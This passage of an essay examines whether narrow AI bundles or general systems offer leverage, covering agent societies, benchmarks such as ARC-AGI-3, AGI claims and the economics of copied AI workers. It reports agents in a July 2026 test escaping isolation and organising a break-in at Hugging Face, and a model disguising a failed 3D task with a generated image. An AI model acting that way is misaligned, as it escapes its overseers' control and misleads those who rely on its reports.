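Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, like any others. Once they have automated enough of them, existing services will build a new one when a client asks for it. The whole collection could then cover almost any task, even though no part of it would be a general agent with goals of its own. Drexler (2019) summed this up in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop that January, writing that the C in CAIS "does the work" of the G in AGI.

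The arrangement has practical advantages. A translation program does not need to contain the machinery for developing AI, so engineers can finish it, test it thoroughly and leave it unchanged. They can also devote far more computing power to developing it than any single use would justify. Drexler concludes that general agents able to rewrite themselves would offer no unique and substantial value. That seems too strong, because some owners would want an agent that makes money with hardly any supervision, and a set of separate services would be of little use to them.

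CAIS is also more than a collection of narrow programs. Some of its services coordinate others, and those that develop new services have to handle requests of every kind, including unprecedented ones. Whatever does that work, whether one program or twenty, can enter new domains, which is the ability the argument for general intelligence describes. Drexler's main example even supports the premise about shared problems. He thinks an excellent translator would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, so a service with one narrow task might need very broad knowledge.

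### Labour without AGI

The forecasting group RethinkX argues in *Myth* (2026) that narrow systems could replace most human labour even if nobody ever builds AGI. It says employers need machines for particular tasks, such as folding laundry, welding a seam or picking fruit, and that a robot can do these without being good at anything else. It points to AlphaFold and AlphaZero as proof that a narrow system can far exceed human ability. Where a robot's software is not yet good enough, a person can operate the robot remotely until the software improves.

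RethinkX advocates the transition it forecasts, so its timetable deserves some suspicion, but it is right that much paid work consists of repeatable tasks. The remote operators are a problem for its case on leverage, because they are human workers and the owner depends on them just as much at a screen as on the warehouse floor. RethinkX also expects that by the 2040s machines will do virtually everything better and more cheaply than people, with or without general intelligence. Together, such machines would have all the breadth of general AI. The disagreement is partly verbal, because RethinkX uses "general intelligence" to mean a human-like, "sapient" mind.

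### Societies of agents

Other researchers think that generality could arise from groups of AI agents, which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call patchwork AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety*. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and divides up the work. A second agent searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

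They expect this mainly because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often prefer a cheaper specialist. Agents from different firms can already use standard protocols to find each other and exchange work. General ability might therefore appear in a network that nobody designed as a whole. It might even appear suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator, the agent that divides and assigns the work.

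Evans and his co-authors go further, arguing that intelligence has always been social. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries did not need to understand the economy his records helped run. They expect more powerful AI to come from richer societies of people and agents, in which an agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their working before they answer, conduct something like a debate among several points of view, and that this debate accounts for their greater accuracy on hard problems. If so, a single model is already a little like a society, but all of its points of view come from one network with one body of knowledge, so the finding is not evidence that separately built narrow programs would add up to a general system.

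*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends the bundle on more philosophical grounds. It argues that human intelligence is itself mostly brittle expertise in particular domains, so an "archipelago" of expert systems would deserve to count as general intelligence. This is partly true, since a chess master may be hopeless at planning a holiday. But a chess master who needs another way to earn a living can train as a plumber, whereas a collection of fixed expert systems gains a new ability only when someone outside it adds one.

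Some proposals about societies of agents assume general ability without trying to explain it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes how agents that are already general might combine into automated corporations with abilities beyond those of any member. The study of agent societies is also at an early stage, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) states that the field has no coherent framework for defining a valid agent society.

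### Splitting up a new problem

One could bundle AlphaGo with a program that dials telephone numbers and another that predicts how badly people think after a poor night's sleep. The bundle would have every skill the phone-call plan requires, but it would not find the plan, because no part of it is designed to recognize that a telephone could affect a game of Go.

Engineers can write a connection for any combination of programs they think of in advance, but ten programs make 45 pairs, and the useful ones may not be obvious. Engineers could instead use ten connections to link every program to one orchestrator. The orchestrator then needs enough knowledge of every domain to divide up an unfamiliar problem and judge whether the answers fit together. In the financial example, the first agent already needs knowledge of what a good report contains. The bundle therefore still needs either human managers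 or a fairly general system, such as a broad language model, that uses the specialists as tools.

Whether a collective of AI systems and humans counts as general depends on who sets the objectives and coordinates the work. Tomašev and colleagues would count a collective of AI systems as general, in a weaker sense, if it did both itself and hired people for specialised or physical jobs. If people choose the objectives and combine the parts, they still supply much of the general ability.

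Combining specialists can be well worth the effort. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model a software firm in which coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. They measure a team's competence by the harmonic mean of its average scores, which stays low if either skill is weak. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Together they average 5 in each skill and have a competence of 5. A single system that scored 3 for both skills would have a competence of 3, which is higher than either specialist's but lower than the pair's.

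However, coordination takes effort, which the model represents with a second score, *c*, for how well workers cooperate. Output per worker is highest when a firm has 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1 members. With *c* at 0.75, the value for coders and writers, the best size is six. At 0.95 it is 34, and as *c* approaches 1 the best size grows without limit. Imas and colleagues chose the assumptions behind these numbers for illustration and do not present the numbers as forecasts. In the model, only better coordination raises the best size, and making each specialist more skilful does not.

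AI agents have so far been rather bad at working together. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed work over or failed to check results properly. On planning tasks with many dependent steps, adding agents reduced performance by 39 to 70 per cent. Newer models may do better, but more capable agents do not automatically make a better team. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) describes an imagined network of intelligent household objects that tries to help a bullied, depressed teenager, and shows how it could raise false alarms, reach a deadlock or act on corrupted information.

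A case from July 2026 is harder to classify. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged some 70,000 messages. They organised a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about 700 of them took part. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, since the agents shared false beliefs about the test and neglected their assigned tasks. It was also a large joint effort that no human had arranged. But the agents already had broad abilities, so the episode is weak evidence about whether narrow programs could organise themselves this way.

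### When the difference stops mattering

For a fixed list of familiar tasks, a bundle of narrow systems can be as useful as a general system and is often cheaper. A plant that has bottled the same drink for twenty years needs machines that fill, cap, label and inspect, and would gain nothing if they could also learn unrelated tasks.

The difference also disappears when the bundle of narrow systems can do the work that engineers and managers now do for it. It would have to recognise that a problem is new, divide it sensibly, find or build any missing specialist system before the answer is needed, and pass results along without losing anything important. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing for this from the outside by checking whether a network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve, across enough domains to count as general.

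Most businesses fall between the bottling plant and that network. They keep facing new problems, and a person has to handle any that the bundle cannot divide or complete.

A general system and a patchwork of narrow ones may be equally capable but controlled by different people. One company can own a general system outright, while the parts of a patchwork may belong to dozens of firms, and any firm whose part is hard to replace can raise its price or withdraw.

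## What existing systems show about generality

A controller choosing between a general system and several narrow ones would want to know whether the general system can do the work of the narrow ones. Researchers have run enough systems on the same tasks to give a partial answer. They have also tested whether a model's abilities improve together and whether it can handle tasks that nobody prepared it for.

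### Programming contests, chess and proteins

The International Olympiad in Informatics is a programming contest for school students. In 2024 it set six problems worth 600 points in total, and contestants had ten hours and up to 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, under the same rules, and describes it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The system started from o1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI gave the model extra training on programming problems, and its engineers designed a strategy for the contest:

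1. Split each problem into the subtasks that earn points.
2. Have the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Run the programs on 256 random inputs and group those whose outputs match.
4. Rank the groups by test results and a learned measure of quality, then submit the best programs, starting with the hardest subtask.

o1-ioi scored 213 points, close to the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the strategy added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer model, without the strategy. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. They scored 395.64 points, comfortably above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had also picked up a way of checking its own work during training. When it could not easily tell whether a fast program was right,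 it wrote a slow, simple one and compared their answers.

The comparison is uneven because o3 had more training and more recent data than o1-ioi. A better test would run o3 with and without the strategy. Specialisation also clearly helped when the underlying model stayed the same. On Codeforces, a contest website, o1 had a rating of 1,673, and the extra contest-specific training and the strategy together raised it by 541 points to 2,214. o3 reached 2,724 without the strategy, a gain over o1 almost twice as large.

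Developers still specialise, often because they don't have the best general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia used a similar method of sampling, grouping and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a full training programme for such contests, with results on the 2025 and 2026 problems. A team that specialises a cheaper model can catch up with the leaders for a while, but it may have to start again when the next general model comes out.

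Specialised systems still lead in chess and in predicting protein structures. A chess engine examines millions of positions a second, and a language model that reasons in sentences has no comparable way to search. AlphaFold works directly with the positions of atoms, which are hard to describe in words. R&D World reported in 2026 that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls its successor, AlphaFold 3, his favourite example of AI because it does only one thing. He suggests that AGI might not be the right goal at present.

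A general system doesn't need to match such specialists when it can use them as tools. An agent with access to a computer can run Stockfish and play its moves, just as a biologist can use AlphaFold without being able to predict a protein's structure herself. If nobody has built the right specialist, though, the agent has to build it or do without.

### Do abilities rise together?

If machines can have general ability, models that are good at one kind of task should tend to be good at others. Researchers can check this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks given to many models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores each. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts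 for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much of the remainder as possible, and so on.

The first component captured about half the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the twelve largest weights were all between 0.19 and 0.30, although those benchmarks range from graduate-level science questions to repairing software. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but poor at understanding video and at very advanced mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The other components looked like noise.

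Other analyses find a larger common factor. It explains 75 per cent of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90 per cent across five benchmarks and 19 models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The share depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. If several of them test much the same thing, a concern raised in the neuropsychological paper, a common factor is almost guaranteed. The number of factors is also unsettled. Among the earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one found three factors and another found two.

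Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart also inflates these correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Similarly, among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Epoch AI's analysis of components also had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

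Even a real common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". If the explanation is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it makes the model better at everything. A model that got better at mathematics would also get better at payroll. If the explanation is contingent, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Getting better at payroll would then require somebody to pay for training on payroll, even if the model had already improved at mathematics.

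Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch thinks that developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries may be stronger evidence, although that training could also transfer widely. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure how well AI does more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. It finds that AI improved steadily across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them, but this pattern would appear in either world.

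The explanation may not matter much to a controller who uses a finished model, since the model has the skills however it got them, but it matters a great deal for new tasks. Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

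### Games without instructions

The closest thing to such a benchmark is a set of 135 video games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The designers tried to make every game unfamiliar. Players see a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, press an undo button or click any cell. They aren't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and their rules mostly differ from those of the public ones.

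The foundation took these precautions because models seemed to have learned the format of its earlier puzzles, which represented colours by numbers. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning included the correct colour for each number, although the prompt had not mentioned colours or named the benchmark.

An AI's score for each level is the number of actions people need divided by the number the AI needs, squared, with a cap on the credit for unusually fast solutions. If people need 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Later levels count for more because they require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

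The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. A score of 100 per cent means roughly matching the median player among those who finished each level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

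In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the private games used for testing commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that determines its inputs, its memory and the tools it can use.

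ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model alike. After each move, it throws away the model's private reasoning and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its reply. Astra's notes were very compact, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long.

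OpenAI had argued in July that the standard harness understated its models' abilities. When its reasoning was kept and long records were condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Memory seems to have helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent in the standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting.

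Comparisons between models should use Astra's 62.7, since the other models' scores come from the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site, like many others, had set Astra's 99.9 beside Sol's 7.8. The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person who forgot every thought after each move and had only her notes would play badly too. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, but customers run the model together with its memory, so the leverage comes from the combination.

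The adapter also differs from a harness that contains advice about the games. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. What the harness's builders had learned did not carry over to the second game. Keeping a record of one's own reasoning, by contrast, would help with almost any long task.

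With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. By Chollet's standard this is real progress, though counting actions measures only the experience a player gains inside the game, not the vast amount of text Astra had already learned from. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each attempt, plus $5 if they succeeded.

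Outsiders can't rule out that Astra trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes such training as a way to raise the score without improving at anything else. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite way to win. ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Whole pieces of paid work

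Two benchmarks from October 2025 come closer to that complexity by giving AI systems the kind of work people are paid to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a customer quote from a price list and international standards. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human's without being told which is which.

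Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the clients' instructions and files, and gave AI systems the same work. One project was a 3D model of a pair of earbuds, with five animations of their features, which took a freelancer 60 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

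| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, designs, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Later score | About 83% (March 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Each score is the share of cases in which judges rated the AI's work at least as good as the human's. The GDPval scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, and OpenAI reported the latest for its model GPT-5.4. GDPval alone might suggest that AI can do most office work, while the Remote Labor Index suggests that it can do very little of what freelancers do.

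Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, attribute the gap to the freelance projects taking people longer and to models being worse with images, sound and 3D objects than with text. Later results favour the second explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, within the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer.

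The same result shows how uneven current systems' abilities are. Models could produce some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or play through a real-time game to test it, which a skilled person does quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* offers an explanation: today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check their answers during training. Programming contests meet both conditions, but bathroom design fails the second because a client can dislike a design for reasons that no program could test.

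The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year, from 2.5 per cent to 15.8 per cent, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. Part of the rise came from giving agents more time and better tools, rather than from better models. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and little of the right software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved it or the budget ran out. These gains still count, because an employer could provide the same resources.

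Failures can also be hard to see. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, it delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The picture should have been produced from the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen, but a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI, the AI passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3 per cent that people had passed.

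This makes the success rate a poor guide to how much labour an employer saves. An architect who gave ten projects to Fable 5 might get back one or two that she could send to a client, but someone would have to examine all ten to find them. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled a similar arrangement for GDPval, in which an expert tries the model, checks the result and does the job herself if it is not good enough. They found that this could still save time and money. The savings grow as models improve, but the arrangement still requires an expert.

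Both benchmarks also leave out much of an ordinary job. The tasks come with complete instructions, and the system never has to ask a colleague what the client meant or follow an unwritten company policy. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it did worse. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even near-perfect scores would change how people work without replacing them, because people would spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, found that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the number of turns doesn't measure whether a client would accept the work.

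### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it the world's most intelligent model and said that it "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The same passage did not mention the lower score. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the beginning of the AGI era and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement included a definition, test or threshold.

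Both men had been more specific earlier in the year. According to R&D World, Brockman then said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing that AGI was here. He expected an AGI that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Meeting that definition depends on how well a system does at its worst tasks, so one superb result is not enough. OpenAI's own figures for Astra include 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on another test, AutomationBench. These scores leave some doubt about whether Astra can do "almost any" such task.

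Huang had said before Astra that AGI had been achieved, but his standard was an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at zero. One can accept his claim and still think AI is nowhere near replacing a workforce.

Others think AGI came years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it arrived with the first large language models, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*). Those models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. His view follows if generality means breadth alone, and by that definition Astra changed little.

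Astra fares less well under definitions based on learning. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A few dozen games are a small sample of human skills, however well Astra plays them, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before AI companies adopted the term, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first. His standard includes all the material a model was trained on before the test, so a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not meet it.

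Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and co-author of the formula for universal intelligence, takes a position in between. His introduction to the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI, written with James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, begins "As we near AGI", which suggests that AGI is close but not yet here. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI allow for this position, because under them a system can be general and still do most tasks less well than a skilled adult.

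Marcus wants a harder test. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited these criteria in reply to Huang. The AGI Society includes them in a table that compares Astra against tests going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Nobody had run Turing's test on Astra, so the table lists only results from earlier GPT models. The Society concludes that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that many of the proposed ones remain untried on Astra.

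Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable, unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped to formalise and verify it. Astra should therefore not be credited with the other model's work when deciding whether it is AGI. Which model did the work matters less for leverage, because OpenAI controls both and can use them together, along with any specialised software it can obtain.

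## From one general system to a large workforce

One capable system working on one job at a time would be worth about as much as one very good employee. The case for unprecedented leverage depends on whoever controls the system being able to run as many copies as the available computers can support.

### What copying changes

A hospital that wants a second heart surgeon has to find another person who has trained for well over a decade, and the hundredth surgeon takes as long to train as the second. A developer pays a great deal to train an AI model once, but can then copy it and pay only to run each copy.

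A copy can also work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times the roughly 40 hours that a full-time employee works. It may get more done in each hour, too. A language model can read a long contract in a minute or so, although it still has to wait for the other side's lawyer to reply. Developers can also improve every copy at once by updating the model, whereas accountants each have to learn a new tax rule for themselves.

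Companies can already grow by hiring, but hiring a thousand people takes months, and those people can refuse the work or leave for a competitor. The controller of a general AI system could start a thousand copies of it in the morning and stop them in the evening.

Copying also changes what scarce skills are worth. Imas and colleagues model an economy of coders and writers that starts with only six coders. Buyers want far more than six people can produce, so each coder earns 1.49 units, about six times the 0.25 she could get by staying out of the industry. Once firms can rent copies of an AI, they have no reason to pay a person more than it would cost to rent the copies that could replace her. A worker whose abilities exactly match the AI's is then worth the cost of running one copy.

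### How many digital workers?

A simple formula gives the number of digital workers that a stock of computers can support:

digital workers = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker

Tokens are the pieces of text, such as a short word or part of a long one, that a language model reads and writes. The last term is the rate at which a model has to produce tokens to keep up with one person. If an hour of a person's work takes the model 180,000 tokens, including its reasoning and failed attempts, the rate is 50 tokens per second.

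Suppose a controller has a million chips, each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second, and each AI worker needs 50 tokens per second. The chips can then support 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 50 = 20 million workers at once. Because these workers run all 168 hours of the week, they work as many hours as 84 million people with forty-hour jobs, about half the number of people who work in the United States. These round figures are illustrative, and changing any of them changes the answer in proportion.

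| | Working at once | As forty-hour workers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20 million | 84 million |
| Ten times as many chips | 200 million | 840 million |
| Ten times as many tokens per second from each chip | 200 million | 840 million |
| Ten times as many tokens per second for each worker | 2 million | 8.4 million |

If all three inputs were wrong by a factor of ten, the number working at once could be as high as 20 billion or as low as 20,000. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what the number depends on than for predicting it.

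The number of tokens per worker is probably the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on the job and on how often the model has to start again. On the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelancers' projects, agents did better with more time and a second agent to criticise their work, but this used more tokens, so the same chips could support fewer agents.

A controller using the same chips must also trade the number of workers against their speed. A chip usually reaches its highest total output by working on text for many copies at once, and giving one copy priority speeds that copy up but lowers the total.

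*Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay by the economist Tom Cunningham, starts with 100 million human-equivalents, roughly the number of high-end chips likely to exist in 2030, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. He assumes the number doubles every year, which he calls a conservative extrapolation, so it would reach 3.2 billion after five years. His starting figure is larger than the 20 million above only because he assumes a hundred times as many chips. He allows one worker per chip, while the illustration allows 20. At 20 per chip, his initial stock would support two billion workers. He doesn't derive the one-to-one ratio, so his figure is a starting point for a thought experiment, not an estimate of how much labour the chips could do. His definition of AGI is also more demanding than the definition of general AI used here, since it requires the system to do every human task, including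 physical ones through a robot. How much all this labour would add to output depends on what else production needs.

The same ratio determines running costs. If a chip costs an illustrative $3 an hour to run and supports 20 workers, each worker costs 15 cents an hour. If each worker needs a hundred times as many tokens, the cost rises to $15 an hour, about twice the American federal minimum wage. Some real systems have cost even more relative to human pay: GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost many times as much per game as ARC Prize paid its human testers. Costs per token have tended to fall, but a system that can do a job may still be expensive to run.

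The price of a copy may also rise above the cost of running it. In the model by Imas and colleagues, firms can rent any number of copies at a fixed price. In reality, controllers have a limited number of chips, and they can charge more if customers want more digital workers than those chips can support.

### More copies of one skill

Anyone can copy a narrow system just as easily, but the extra copies soon run out of useful work. By 2022 DeepMind had published AlphaFold's predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, nearly all that scientists had catalogued, so a million more copies would have had little left to predict. A company with a million copies of AlphaZero could play a million games of chess at once, but there would be little demand for them.

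Even where demand is unlimited, more of one skill doesn't make up for a lack of another. In the model, twelve coders produce 59.5 units, while six coders and six writers produce 165.3. A general system can avoid this problem because its controller can assign some copies to write code and others to write the manual, then move them all to different work the next month.

But if the system is jagged, every copy has the same weakness. A thousand copies of a model that codes brilliantly and writes badly will still write badly, whereas people's strengths vary more. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Imas and his colleagues tested 100 people in six subjects, from mathematics to economics, and found that doing well in one did little to predict doing well in the others. Pairs of people with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs. Imas and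 his colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", and it allows a team of people to beat an AI that is better than the average person.

### Competence and coordination

A controller with 20 million digital workers also has to get them to work together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, that coordination as well as competence could determine when AI transforms the economy. In their model, competence is how well workers do particular tasks, and it raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination is how well workers divide the work, pass it on and build on what colleagues have done. It determines how large a firm can grow before additional workers make it less productive.

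In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why, if organising work inside a firm has advantages, one giant firm does not employ everybody. Firms stay smaller partly because people have limited attention, lose information when they hand over work, and look after their own careers. Good managers can raise the limit on a firm's size a little. The example includes two coordinators who are weak at both coding and writing and would rank last on a test of individual skill. By improving cooperation, they raise the best size of a firm from six people to seven, and they earn nearly ten times what they could earn outside the industry.

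Copies of one AI system could in principle coordinate much better than people do, because they can hand over a complete record of their work instead of a summary and have no careers to protect. In the model of the firm, growth always raises output per worker if the coordination score *c* is above 1, but eventually lowers it if *c* is below 1. The part of output per worker that depends on *c* is (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1), where *m* is the number of workers. For a firm of a million copies, this factor is 0.58 when *c* is 0.96 and 1.74 when *c* is 1.04, so raising *c* by 0.08 triples output per worker. The same improvement adds only 18 per cent in a firm of seven.

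Imas and colleagues use the two abilities to define four regimes. They work through each regime for an economy of 14 people (six coders, six writers and the two coordinators) with two markets. The large market buys any amount at a fixed price, while the small one buys at most 200 units.

| Regime | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | AI firms in the large market | The 14 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
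| Minimal AGI | At least the human average | At least the human average, but below 1 | About seven copies each | All keep their jobs, for less pay |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than every human | No higher than 1 | About seven copies each | Coders and writers move to the small market; coordinators work with AI |
| Supercooperative AI | Not better than the best human at every task | Above 1 | One giant firm | Coders and writers keep their jobs; some coordinators lose theirs |
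| Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human | Above 1 and better than every human | One giant firm | Coders and writers still work in the small market; coordinators lose their jobs |

Wages therefore fall before employment does. With minimal AGI, specialists' pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, though nobody is out of work, so steady employment is weak evidence that AI is having no effect. With supercompetent AI, coordinators earn more than specialists (0.48 versus 0.39) because they make a team of very capable copies more productive. They lose that advantage once the copies can coordinate themselves.

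People keep some jobs alongside a superintelligence in this example because a copy of the AI costs 1 unit to run, while a person will work for as little as 0.25. People can therefore be worth hiring even though they are worse at everything. Imas and colleagues consider only an AI at the threshold of superintelligence, and do not claim that the jobs would survive further improvement. When they raise the lowest acceptable wage to 1, people lose their jobs much sooner. In one case, AI's skills improve within a mixed firm, which employs fewer and fewer specialists until none are left. In the other, AI's coordination improves until, at a score of about 0.85, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than firms of people, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

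The predicted path of firm size is also uneven. Firms first shrink because a manager can do more with a few agents. Past the coordination threshold a giant firm appears, but it may later need fewer copies as each one produces more and the market fills up. Some early data show that startups built around AI employ about 25 per cent fewer people than others founded at the same time. This fits the first stage, though these startups may simply be in businesses that need fewer people.

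The distinction between competence and coordination seems more useful than the exact thresholds. Imas and colleagues call the formula in their example a little "ad hoc" and present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. They also expect regulation, competition between AI providers and capacity limits to keep any firm from growing indefinitely. Infobae adds that the researchers' employer sells AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, still list the effects of agents on markets and organisations among the open questions for economists.

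Present systems appear to be well below the threshold. Agent teams have failed in the ways described earlier, and Imas and colleagues cite experiments by the philosopher Toby Ord in which output grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 0.48 to 0.68. Ten times as many agents therefore produced only about three to five times as much. If the pattern held far beyond the teams in those experiments, 20 million copies working on one project would match the output of between 3,000 and 92,000 agents working separately. These figures leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. They also don't apply to separate jobs, since 20 million copies that each keep one shop's accounts hardly need to coordinate.

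Coordination may also improve without better models. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial marketplace in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money based on what they contribute, and gradually specialise. The institute says this supports the idea that better rules can make a group of agents more capable even if the individual models stay the same. If so, testing models individually could miss the change that matters most for the economy.

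### Fleets already at work

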